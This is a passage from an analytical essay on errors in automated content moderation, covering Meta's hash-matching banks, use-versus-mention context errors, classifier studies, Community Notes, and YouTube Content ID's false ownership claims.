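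Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the rule works, because Meta gave the Board its guidance in confidence. Its public summary leaves out how many matches trigger a pause, how long reviewers have and whether any banks are exempt. The Board had also asked for a year of data on how quickly Meta was removing wrong entries. Meta mentions no such data in the summary, but it now considers the recommendation complete and will give no further updates.

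Meta refused the request to publish the rate of wrong entries for each policy. It argued in 2023 that figures for banks alone could confuse people, because a later step may correct an earlier error. This is reasonable, since a wrong entry does much less damage if a moderator checks each match than if software deletes the post immediately. The share of wrong entries would also have made the bank with the viral cartoon look 99.9% accurate. But the Board had also asked for the amount of content affected by wrong entries, which would have addressed that problem.

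Meta has since published error rates for its platforms as a whole in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. It also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, so Meta could still have wrongly removed hundreds of millions of them.

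Because these figures count removals rather than bank entries, they reflect the effect of a viral error. But they combine matching with classifiers and human decisions, so they don't show how much banks contribute. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, but doesn't say which system had the bug.

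As of 2026, Meta's enforcement report doesn't appear to give error rates for banks or for individual policies. For hateful conduct, Meta reports how many posts it acted on, how many of those decisions users appealed and how many posts it restored. The count of restored posts includes some restored because circumstances had changed, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. EU law requires large platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, but a single error rate for all automated tools wouldn't show how many errors came from wrong entries in a bank.

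### Scattered errors and errors in one batch

Human reviewers also make mistakes without banks, and defenders of matching can argue that scattered mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove a harmless cartoon 5% of the time, and people upload 100,000 copies. If a different reviewer judges each copy independently, the platform should expect about 5,000 wrong removals. If one reviewer judges the cartoon once and software applies the decision to every copy, the average is still 5,000, but there is a 95% chance of no wrong removals and a 5% chance of 100,000.

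The platform would have to review every removed copy again to find all of the 5,000 scattered errors, because it couldn't identify the rest from the first few. It needs only one correct review of the cartoon to find the 100,000 identical errors, since it can then search its records for every post that the entry removed and restore them all.

Matching also lets a platform review each decision more carefully. It could ask ten people, including some who know the country, to judge the cartoon before banking it. That would take ten reviews, compared with 100,000 if each copy were judged separately. A platform that uses matching only to save money gives up this advantage.

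In the Colombian case, the errors were easy to find, and Meta evidently had the records to undo them, because it reversed the remaining removals once the Board stepped in. But it had no one responsible for acting on the alert. Consistent errors are easier to correct only if the platform groups appeals by bank entry and gives someone the authority and a deadline to deal with them. Correction was also easier in this case because every copy of the cartoon deserved the same treatment. If only some copies of an item are harmless, one decision about the bank entry can't correct all the removals.

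Mistakes become harder to correct when several companies use the same bank. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a database of hashes that its members share. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites figures of 320,000 distinct images and videos and 2.3 million hashes, about seven hashes per item. If one of those items had been included by mistake, the forum would have to delete all of that item's hashes, and each company that had acted on them would have to find and restore the posts it had removed. A user who won an appeal at one company would have no guarantee that the others would hear of it.

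Some harm also can't be undone, even with complete records. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that in autumn 2026 Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate in Florida. Those errors may not have involved a bank. But if a wrong entry in a bank took down a campaign's video in the last week before a vote, restoring it a month later, as Meta did with the Colombian cartoon, would be too late to help the campaign.

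## The same words or pictures put to a different use

A bank with no wrong entries can still produce context errors, which happen when someone posts correctly labelled material for a purpose that doesn't deserve the label.

### Footage, a denial and a list of slurs

In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall in Moscow. Meta's specialists reviewed a posted video of the shooting, decided to remove it and added it to a bank of videos used for matching. Two other Facebook users then posted the same footage. One asked what was happening to Russia and offered prayers for the victims, and the other wrote that there was no place in the world for terrorism. Meta's software matched both posts to the banked video and removed them, according to the Oversight Board's decision later that year.

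These removals were correct under Meta's rules, which banned footage showing the moment of such an attack on visible victims, whatever the poster's reason for sharing it. But the Board found them inconsistent with Meta's human rights responsibilities. It had Meta restore the posts behind a warning screen, and recommended that Meta let people share such footage to report the news, condemn the attack or raise awareness. Once a rule has those exceptions, a matcher that removes every copy will make context errors.

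Speed is the best argument for the stricter rule. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day, 1.2 million of them at upload. Reading the captions would have taken 12,500 hours at half a minute per post.

The same removals can destroy evidence. In 2020, Human Rights Watch rechecked 5,396 pieces of social media content cited in its reports on abuses and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. That figure doesn't show how many a matcher took down or how many the uploaders deleted. Investigators who use a video of an air strike ten years from now will need the full footage, including the parts a platform would least like to show.

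The Board's 2021 decision on the "two buttons" meme concerns a false claim that someone repeated in order to mock it. A Facebook user in the United States posted a comment with a cartoon of a sweating man choosing between two red buttons, with the Turkish flag in place of his face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie", and the other claimed that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it. The joke is that the Turkish government wants to press both. Two moderators each thought the comment broke a different rule. Facebook removed it, but a majority of the Board had it restored.

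Slurs cause similar trouble when the people they target write about them. In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption explained the words and said that the account didn't condone their use. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again when another user reported it, and restored it again after a further internal review. The Board ruled in 2022 that Meta should never have removed the post.

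Context errors therefore don't require a bank, or even a machine, though a bank multiplies them.

### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters, or that Dan said "bananas", mentions it. The Instagram account mentioned the slurs, and the cartoonist mentioned the denial of the genocide.

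The distinction also applies fairly well to pictures. A television station that shows a gunman's video is reporting what he filmed, much as a newspaper quotes what he wrote. But a video has no quotation marks, and people who quote each other online often leave them out. A fingerprint of a sentence or a picture is the same whether someone is quoting it or using it as their own.

Some material, such as images of child abuse, is unacceptable even when someone posts it only to discuss it. People also disagree about whether a writer who reports a slur should spell it out. The distinction between using and mentioning material matters only when its acceptability depends on what the poster means by it, as it does for propaganda, hate speech and most false claims.

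### Programs that flag the rebuttal

Classifiers that read text can in principle tell use from mention, because the clues are often in the same post. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers do this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Counterspeech is writing that answers hateful or misleading posts. The researchers used 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply that rebutted it. In one pair, the statement called the COVID-19 vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeated those words and explained why they were wrong. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, and social media users and recruited volunteers wrote the replies to false claims.

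The researchers first asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of the three they tried, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to false claims. It made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time.

Then they asked whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, as a moderator would. They also tried several older classifiers, including Perspective, a widely used tool that scores comments for toxicity.

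| Program | Replies to hate flagged as hate | Hate missed | Replies to false claims flagged as false | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% | not tested | not tested |
| RoBERTa fake news | not tested | not tested | 97.9% | 5.1% |

The last program flagged nearly everything, true or false. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it mistook a mention of harmful language for use, but only 4.5% of those in which it correctly recognised the mention. This suggests that the confusion causes some of the wrong flags, although a reply that is hard to read could also cause both errors.

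Surface wording seems to have mattered too. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and about 1% of those that defended women. Among replies to false claims, it flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, perhaps because people quote the harshest language word for word. Gligorić and colleagues report that polite corrections full of words like "vaccine" and "mRNA" did worse than replies that called something fake or a lie. This last result needs rechecking because the paper's formula and text define the two groups in opposite ways.

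On average, a reply in this test shared a run of only about 3.4 words with the statement it answered. That makes the test much easier than a contrast pair, in which the two items are almost identical. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are far better at interpreting text, so a system built now would probably make fewer of these errors.

Even GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer replies when the researchers defined use and mention for it, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, added worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for replies to hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for replies to false claims. But GPT-4 also caught slightly less of the actual hate and false claims. Its detection rate fell from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate and from 92.0% to 89.6% for false claims.

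Whether that is a good trade depends on how common rebuttals are. With 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 rebuttals, the new instructions would save 73 rebuttals and let through 24 more hateful posts. With 10,000 hateful posts, saving the same 73 rebuttals would let through about 240 more. A platform might still prefer that, since silencing someone defending herself can be worse than missing one insult among thousands. People could also learn to disguise abuse as quotation, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that their instructions might protect it.

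### PIXELMOD and the false electoral map

Twitter inconsistently put warning labels on posts about the 2020 American election. Three tweets might show the same false map, on which Donald Trump wins 410 electoral votes, and only one would carry a warning. In *PIXELMOD*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) built a system to find the tweets that Twitter had failed to label.

PIXELMOD starts from a picture that the platform has already labelled. It computes the picture's PDQ fingerprint, searches a database of 19.7 million pictures from tweets, and retrieves every picture whose fingerprint differs in at most 90 of the 256 bits. This threshold is very loose (PDQ's developers suggest about 32), so the system also reads the text inside each retrieved picture and discards pictures whose text has almost nothing in common with the original's. Reading the text takes about a fifth of a second, but the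 system only does this for pictures that pass the first step, which were about 1% of the total.

The two steps work well together. On a test built from 50 pictures, 99.0% of the pictures PIXELMOD returned were true likenesses, and it found 97.9% of the likenesses. PDQ alone at the suggested threshold was equally precise but found only 79.8%. PIXELMOD's recall may be overstated because the researchers looked for likenesses only among pictures that PDQ or pHash had retrieved at a loose threshold, so a heavily cropped copy that neither hash retrieved wouldn't count as a miss. They also chose PIXELMOD's settings using the same 50 pictures.

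The researchers then tested PIXELMOD on tweets about the election. Of 4,267 pictures from tweets that Twitter had labelled, they kept only 959, because most of the others contained nothing misleading. One of those was an ordinary Pepe the Frog meme from a tweet whose text claimed fraud. Matching against all 4,267 pictures would have extended the warning to innocent tweets that used the same meme. Using the 959, PIXELMOD found 40,244 tweets that were candidates for a warning, of which Twitter had labelled 2,950.

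For a sample of 50 of these pictures, Paudel and colleagues report that 0.99% of the system's detections were false and that it missed 2.06% of the similar pictures. Twitter's labelling had missed 95% of those similar pictures. This is a strong case for matching, because without it, whether a picture got a warning depended largely on luck.

However, none of these figures measures context errors. The researchers say they check the "context" of a picture, but they mean the text inside it. They didn't judge whether each tweet deserved a warning. They say they assumed instead that a picture similar to a misleading one would also be misleading. A journalist's tweet that showed the false map to debunk it would therefore count as a correct detection. If one in ten of the tweets did this, the precision of the warnings would be about 89%, however good the matching.

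The text check wouldn't always catch a denial inside the picture either, because it needs a similarity of only 0.05 to pass. The toilet-paper banner and its denial would score 1/6, or 0.17, even if the program compared sequences of four whole words. The researchers wanted the check to distinguish a picture of Trump with the word "Fraud" from the same picture in a television graphic, and it can do that.

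Paudel and colleagues want moderators to make the final decision because even a 0.99% rate of false detections may be too high for an automatic system. Among 40,244 candidates, that rate would mean about 400 wrong warnings. A better reason is that a moderator who opens the tweet can see the sentence above the map. The moderator can also catch a seed picture that should never have been in the bank.

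### A second vote before a note spreads

X, formerly Twitter, now relies largely on its users for such warnings. In Community Notes, a contributor writes a short note on a misleading post, and other contributors rate the note. X shows it publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful.

The vote on a Community Note decides only whether the note belongs on one post. In 2023 Twitter began an experiment with spreading notes to copies of a picture, at first only for posts with a single image, according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. If a note's writer marked it as being about the image, it appeared on every matching post. Only the writer vouched for the assumption that what is true of one copy is true of the rest.

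When an AI program writes a note about a picture on X, contributors now also have to approve showing it on other posts with that picture, according to a proposed addition to X's developer documentation. An AI writer may write such a note if, over the past 90 days, it has had at least 100 more notes rated helpful than unhelpful. When the picture appears in other posts, the software records a match but keeps the note hidden there until contributors agree that it isn't specific to the original post and would help on all posts that include the picture.

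A vote on whether a note fits every copy is harder to win when each side is counted separately. Suppose a note needs at least five raters from each side and 80% agreement within each. Ninety people from one side and ten from the other vote, and 81 of the ninety say yes but only five of the ten do. The note would pass a simple count with 86%, but it fails the two-sided rule. The five who objected may have noticed that half the copies come from people making fun of the picture.

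Meta has a similar step. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, the company asks people who rate a note whether it should also go on identical or nearly identical posts in the same app. If enough raters agree, Meta adds the note to those posts. Meta first publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree on it. It doesn't say whether the decision to add the note to other posts has to meet the same test, or how many raters count as enough.

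The second vote is a good compromise between reviewing every copy and trusting the software. People decide once, for a whole group of posts, whether a note carries over. The vote also favors notes about the picture itself over notes about a particular post. "This photograph shows a flood in 2015" is true wherever the photograph appears, and it does no harm even under a post that makes the same point. "This user is lying about yesterday's storm" may be useful on the post it was written for, but it could defame someone else who posts the same photograph.

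Raters can't check a note against future posts, so a note that fits every copy today may not fit a parody posted next month. At Meta, the author of a post can ask for another review, but the note stays up in the meantime. The damage is limited because a note doesn't hide the post or reduce its reach.

Votes also take time. ProPublica looked at 2,000 posts on X that spread debunked claims after the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, and about 80% had no note. Some pictures carried a note in one post and none in another, even though X had announced better matching partway through the period. Notes that did appear typically took hours. Requiring a second vote can only slow the spread of notes further, but X has evidently decided that the delay is worth it for notes that software writes.

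### Can a language model read the context instead?

A language model could do much of this work without a vote. It would easily distinguish a post offering prayers for the victims from one praising the attack. A platform could keep its bank, have a model read each matching post and remove only the copies it classified as propaganda. Gligorić and colleagues got a sharp improvement from better instructions, which suggests that this extra check would prevent many context errors.

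Meta is already moving in this direction, though it hasn't said whether its models check the matches from its banks. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing moderation tools built on large language models in March 2026. According to a *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites, models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

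Meta says the change has made moderation more accurate. In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), it said the models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average" and find 10% more violations. In March it claimed that, for adult sexual solicitation, the models caught twice as many violations as review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*.

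These claims are plausible, and human reviewers aren't hard to beat, as the two-buttons meme showed. But an average error rate is a poor measure of how well a model handles context. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, 900 are simple and 100 depend on context. People get 70 of the simple ones and 30 of the others wrong, for a total of 100 mistakes. A model gets 42 of the simple ones and 45 of the others wrong, for a total of 87. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more where context matters. The real pattern could just as well be the reverse, but Meta hasn't published a breakdown that would show it.

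Employees told the *Guardian* that the models miss context and nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up, Dupré reports. The employees gave no error rates, and they have seen colleagues lose their jobs to the software, which may bias them. But they see cases that outsiders don't, and a company-wide average error rate could easily hide a problem in Amharic or Urdu.

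The wrongful bans in the news are weaker evidence against moderation by language models than they appear. Constantin describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers and lost her accounts in March over alleged fraud. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts that the *New York Times* raised. If that is true, these cases are evidence against the older systems that language models are replacing.

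The protest coalition No Kings lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes during its day of action in October 2026. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said its security systems had detected someone using a Claude tool to read profiles and posts. Wallace notes that the explanation changed overnight, which makes it harder to trust, but neither version involves a model misreading a post.

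In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta's automatic translation had turned the comment "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio, future president". The Portuguese words for prisoner and president look alike. A human or automated moderator relying on the translation would have mistaken an insult for an endorsement.

Meta could test whether models can judge context by using contrast pairs, in which one post uses a picture or phrase and the other mentions it, and publish the results by language. The test would still cover only context in the post itself. It would miss the context when, for example, a survivor of an attack uploads ten seconds of footage without a caption because her friends know who she is.

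An appeal is Hanson's chance to explain. In March, Meta said that people would stay in charge of the most complex decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts, according to MediaPost. According to Constantin, by July more than 60,000 users had signed a petition for human review of such appeals, and Hanson's had ended in an automated rejection that allowed no further review. A model could handle her appeal well if it read her explanation and could check it. If it only looks at the same ten seconds again, it will probably make the same mistake.

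## When the original is treated as the copy

A language model can often tell from a video's caption why somebody posted it. It has much less evidence for deciding who owns a recording that two people have uploaded and both claim, because the two files can be identical even if one person made the recording and the other stole it.

### Likeness has no direction

A copy resembles its original exactly as much as the original resembles the copy, so a program that measures resemblance can't determine who copied whom. If videos A and B match, the maker of B may have copied A, the maker of A may have copied B, or both may have used a third source, as when two news channels show the same NASA footage. The distance between the fingerprints can be the same in all three cases.

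Files contain some clues about which one is the original. Copies tend to be smaller and more compressed, and a whole film contains any clip cut from it. But a news broadcast also contains the clips it borrows. In spring 2026 an Italian news channel showed footage from NVIDIA's demonstration of its DLSS 5 graphics technology. YouTube's software then treated the broadcast as the protected work, and NVIDIA's own video briefly came down, according to Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* (2026). A program that assumed the longer item was the original would make the same mistake.

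Upload dates are better evidence, but they show who posted something first, not who made it. A studio may register a 1985 film this year, long after pirates uploaded it. The maker may also not be the owner, because she may have sold her rights or made the work for an employer. Like the two kinds of Brillo box in Danto's example, the rival files differ in their history. A platform has to learn that history from outside the files, such as from a contract, a register or someone's word. The matcher then applies that information, true or false, to every copy it finds.

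### How Content ID assigns a recording to an owner

YouTube's Content ID relies mostly on the claimant's word. Approved rights holders supply reference files of the songs, films or broadcasts they say they own, and YouTube automatically claims any matching upload for them.

Music needs two kinds of matching because most songs involve two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. A recording match finds the same recorded performance, such as a hit single playing behind a holiday video. A melody match finds the same tune, so that a songwriter's publisher can claim an amateur's cover. To do this, it has to ignore much of what distinguishes one performance from another, which causes trouble with old music. If a record company registers a recording of a Bach prelude, the software can match it to a video of another pianist playing the same piece. The match is correct, but the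 company doesn't own the prelude.

As in Meta's Rights Manager, the claimant decides in advance whether to block matching videos, take their advertising revenue or just monitor them. Blocking does the most obvious harm to a lawful upload, and it is the main concern behind the EU's limits on copyright filters. But claimants chose to take the revenue for over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that claims usually don't affect a user's account, unlike formal requests to remove a video, which can lead to a copyright strike. However, YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes while a claim is active, whatever the claimant chose.

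A record company that finds its song in a wedding video can earn a little from it without making the couple take the video down, which is an improvement on what came before. YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion in this way by the end of 2024. In 2025 it processed 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before and far more than any court or office of human reviewers could have handled.

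YouTube accepts that it is "not in a position" to establish who owns a work or whether an uploader has a licence, so it restricts who can use the system. In 2025 it had approved 7,626 rights holders, and 4,454 of them made claims. There is a good case for this restriction. In the second half of 2023, YouTube's reviewers judged that about 6% of removal requests from its public web form were likely false assertions of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its restricted removal tools. A false request through the form usually affects one video or a handful, but a bad reference file can affect thousands.

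Honest rights holders also submit bad reference files. A news channel once uploaded a broadcast that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that showed the footage, including NASA's. Something similar happens when a talk show registers a whole episode that includes a clip from a new film, and the software claims the filmmaker's own upload of the clip. The broadcaster owns most of the file but is wrongly treated as the owner of all of it.

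Others exploit the same weakness. In April 2026 the YouTuber Nubzombie lost control of a video of him playing the 2001 game *Silent Hill 2*. Someone had added an AI-generated voice to "Promise", a track that Akira Yamaoka wrote for the game, and registered the result. Techdirt reported that when Nubzombie posted a video complaining about this, he received a second claim from someone else whose track also copied "Promise". The voice made the first track a new recording of a sort, but the part that matched Nubzombie's video was Yamaoka's music.

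YouTube's staff use software and manual checks to find suspicious reference files, then ask the rights holder to cut out the doubtful segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If nobody replies, YouTube deletes the reference. It also releases every claim that came from a deleted file or segment, though someone has to discover the bad file first. Meta's appeals failed to produce this kind of correction in the case of the Colombian cartoon.

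### Twelve million disputes

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and 67.42% of those disputes ended in their favour. These figures don't establish that more than 99% of all claims were right, or that two-thirds were wrong.

A dispute goes first to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses. An uploader who loses can appeal, which gives the claimant seven days to release the claim or ask YouTube to remove the video. The uploader can answer a removal with a counter notification, a legal statement that she has the right to use the material. If YouTube accepts the statement as complete and clear, it restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has started a court case.

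The claimant decides the first two challenges to its own claim. A court can settle who owns the work, but in 2025 only 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached the stage at which the claimant has to sue to pursue the claim further, and fewer than 1% of those, at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

The outcome of a dispute therefore doesn't prove whether the claim was right. A dispute can succeed against a valid claim because the claimant missed the deadline or didn't think a few pence of advertising revenue was worth an argument. When a dispute fails, the party that rejected it is the one that stood to gain from rejecting it.

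Many errors also never lead to a dispute. An uploader who earns nothing from a video has little reason to care who gets the revenue, and one who does care may be afraid of losing a dispute. *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) found that most of the creators interviewed censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting it. Fear of punishment over copyright and the difficulty of using appeals both contributed. A musician who leaves out a song she was entitled to use doesn't appear in YouTube's figures, because there is no claim for her to dispute.

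Uploaders lost 1.4 million disputes over claims from the second half of 2023 and appealed only 6% of them. Yet 54% of all appeals over claims from that period succeeded, and in 2025 the share was 75%. The uploaders who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't, but it would be surprising if none of the other 1.3 million disputes had merit.

Uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims in 2025, or 0.35% of the total. Like the successful appeals at Pinterest and Meta, these disputes reveal little about the cases nobody contested. Measuring the error rate requires testing the software on videos whose legal status is already known.

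### Uploading music that nobody owns

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert built such a test in *Out of Tune*. They uploaded videos with music to YouTube, kept them private and recorded how Content ID responded. Only some of the music was under copyright. By the time Bechtold presented the results at a conference of intellectual property scholars, the team had uploaded more than 10,000 videos. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet published her notes on the talk (Tushnet (2025), *IPSC*).

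One part of the audit used public domain compositions, in recordings that the performers had released under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Nobody should have been able to claim these videos, but Content ID flagged 45% of them. Bechtold still concluded that the matching technology works well. It usually recognised the music, but a fingerprint match could not show whether the claimant had any right to that music.

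The two questions overlap a little. According to Tushnet's notes, Content ID can't tell different performances of Bach apart, so some of the false claims may have come from a record company that owns one recording and received a match for another. That would be a fault in the matching as well as in the record of ownership. An audience member objected that a system that receives only recordings can't really hold a composition. Bechtold agreed, and left open whether the software can extract the underlying tune.

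Bechtold and colleagues attribute the false claims largely to "copyright trolls". According to Tushnet's notes, one claimant, LatinAutorPerf, made three times as many claims as the next, Universal. That count alone doesn't show fraud, because a badly kept catalogue could produce just as many of the same errors. Someone at the talk pointed out that a troll usually enforces rights it has, and that claiming music nobody owns is closer to fraud. Either way, such claims can be profitable because they usually divert revenue instead of blocking the video, so few people complain.

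The 45% is the share of free music that drew a claim, not the share of Content ID claims that are wrong. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos with music, 500 with free music and 9,500 with owned music. If the software claims 45% of the first group and 55% of the second, which is close to what the audit found for owned music, it will make 225 wrong claims and 5,225 right ones, so only about 4% of its claims will be wrong. That is still about twelve times the share of claims that uploaders get released through disputes, though the real proportion of free music on YouTube is unknown.

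The errors would also fall mostly on a small group. A gamer or a wedding photographer may never encounter one, while someone who plays only Bach or old ballads could have claims against half her videos. Years ago, the German music professor Ulrich Kaiser posted a video about his collection of copyright-free recordings, with some of the music in the background, and received a claim in less than three minutes. He then opened a test account and received claims over Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

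Copyright terms also differ by country. The United States protects many older works for 95 years from publication, while EU countries protect them until 70 years after the author's death. A piece published in 1928 by a composer who died in 1960 entered the public domain in the United States at the start of 2024 but stays protected in the EU until the end of 2030. A correct claim would therefore apply in the EU but not in the United States. For such compositions, Content ID flagged the video worldwide in 60% of cases.

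The audit also found the opposite error: 45.4% of 4,000 tracks taken from Spotify drew no claim. Major labels' tracks drew more claims than those of smaller companies, which Bechtold and colleagues attribute mainly to YouTube's rules on who can use Content ID. Small labels can go through a distributor, but distributors usually keep 20% to 30% of the revenue. Not all of these tracks are necessarily under-enforced, since some owners may not mind, and Tushnet suggested that some of the "small labels" might be Spotify's own filler music, which nobody looks for elsewhere. But many of these recordings may have no entry in the bank under their real owner's name, so someone else could register them.

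### Murphy Campbell's songs

Two separate things happened to Murphy Campbell, a singer of traditional Appalachian songs from North Carolina, and people often run them together.

In January 2026 a folk musician found songs on her Spotify profile that she hadn't uploaded. She had performed them on YouTube, but the vocals sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had made AI covers from her performances and uploaded them under her name. O'Brien (2026) ran one of the songs through two AI detectors for *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, and both rated it as probably AI-generated. This impersonation didn't involve Content ID.

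The copyright claims came two months later. On 25 March, the day *Rolling Stone* published an article about the fake songs, someone using the name Murphy Rider uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID. The videos never became public, but they were the basis for claims on several of Campbell's own videos. YouTube told her that she was "now sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her video of "Darling Corey".

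Nobody owns the songs themselves. One of them, "In the Pines", dates back to at least the 1870s. But a singer who records such a song has a copyright in her recording. As Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) points out, if Murphy Rider's files matched Campbell's recordings, the copyright in question was Campbell's.

Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, replied that the company had released the claims and banned the user. He denied any connection between Vydia and the AI covers. He also argued that AI had played no part in the claims, because YouTube's reference files "require an exact match" and an AI cover wouldn't produce one. He said someone had noticed that Campbell's recordings weren't in the databases distributors use to recognise registered music, and had "exploited the system to file the song first".

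"Exact" is too strong, because YouTube's transparency report describes adapting Content ID to uploaders who shift a recording's pitch to avoid detection. But LaManna's main point is plausible, since the easiest way to make a file that matches Campbell's recording is to copy it, which takes no AI. O'Brien understandably finds the timing suspicious, but the magazine article may have drawn a second opportunist to an unregistered singer. Outsiders can't check because the reference videos were never public.

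LaManna also defended Vydia's record: of the more than 6 million claims it had filed through Content ID, 0.02%, or about 1,200, turned out to be invalid. He called that rate amazing by industry standards, and it is lower than the 0.35% of claims that uploaders across YouTube got released in 2025. But the rate includes only errors that somebody found, and Campbell, unlike most folk singers, already had the attention of the press when the claims reached her.

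The case also exposes a gap in YouTube's main safeguard, which is to limit Content ID to a few thousand approved partners. Distributors are among those partners and file claims for their customers, so Murphy Rider needed only an account with Vydia. LaManna remarked in early April that Campbell's music was still not registered, so someone else could have tried the same thing through another distributor.

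A company can get a musician's own recording taken down without falsely registering it. In October 2026 Samantha Shokin found that her performance of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" had disappeared from YouTube after a copyright strike by Media Nov Records. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that the recording was five years old and the company had existed for about one. A strike comes from a removal request, not a Content ID claim, so Shokin could go straight to a counter notification. She filed two, but YouTube rejected both because it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. The claim ended only when it was withdrawn, as IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reported the day after Gault's article appeared.

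Such rejections are normal. YouTube turned down 76% of the counter notifications it received over removals from late 2023, either because they lacked something the law requires or because they didn't explain the uploader's right to the material. But in Shokin's case YouTube already had useful evidence, since her video had been on the site for about four years. A rule that requires human review when the video is years older than the claimant's file, or than the claimant, would have sent this claim to a reviewer. The rule would only stop the software from acting before a person had looked. It couldn't decide the case, because record companies do register old albums late.

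A company called Loopmasters had been selling Shokin's voice in a pack of samples without knowing it was hers, and dozens of electronic artists had used it. One of their tracks has more than 4 million views. If any of these artists registered a track with Content ID, the software could match Shokin's original to it, and the artist could collect money for her singing. Songs built on licensed beats cause the same problem, and YouTube names them as a common source of invalid references.

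### Looking at the address as well as the page

Security engineers face the same problem when they look for phishing, in which a criminal copies a bank's login page to collect people's passwords. A detector that judged pages only by their resemblance to the bank's login page would flag the real page first, because nothing resembles it more closely. If a million customers log in to the real page in a day and 200 visit the fake, the detector would raise 5,000 false alarms for every true one.

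Phishpedia, which Yun Lin and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by using similarity only to identify the brand a page claims to represent, then checking the page's address to judge whether the claim is true. One neural network finds the logo in a picture of the page, and a second compares it with the logos of 181 well-known brands. If the logo matches, the program looks up the brand's web addresses and raises an alarm only if the page is at a different one. In a 30-day trial on new websites, Phishpedia found 1,704 phishing pages, including 1,133 that had escaped every security engine on VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many scanners.

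This works because web addresses are an unusually good outside record. Only one party controls an address at any time, banks publish theirs, and a program can check one instantly. Copyright has no comparable record. It exists as soon as somebody makes a recording, without registration, and the owner can split it by country, sell it or license it to several people at once, so two channels can lawfully post the same film.

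Phishpedia still inherits the faults of its list. If a bank opens a new site at an address that isn't on the list, the detector treats the original as the copy, just as Content ID did with NASA. If criminals break into the bank's real website and put their page there, the detector raises no alarm. A logo can also appear on an innocent page, such as a shop's login page with a button for signing in through Google. Later systems address some of these problems. PhishIntention (2022) also checks whether the page collects login details. KnowPhish (2024) expands the list to about 20,000 brands, and PhishLLM (2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model that identifies the brand a page presents and the address that belongs to it. If the model gets these wrong, it does the same damage as a wrong entry in the list.

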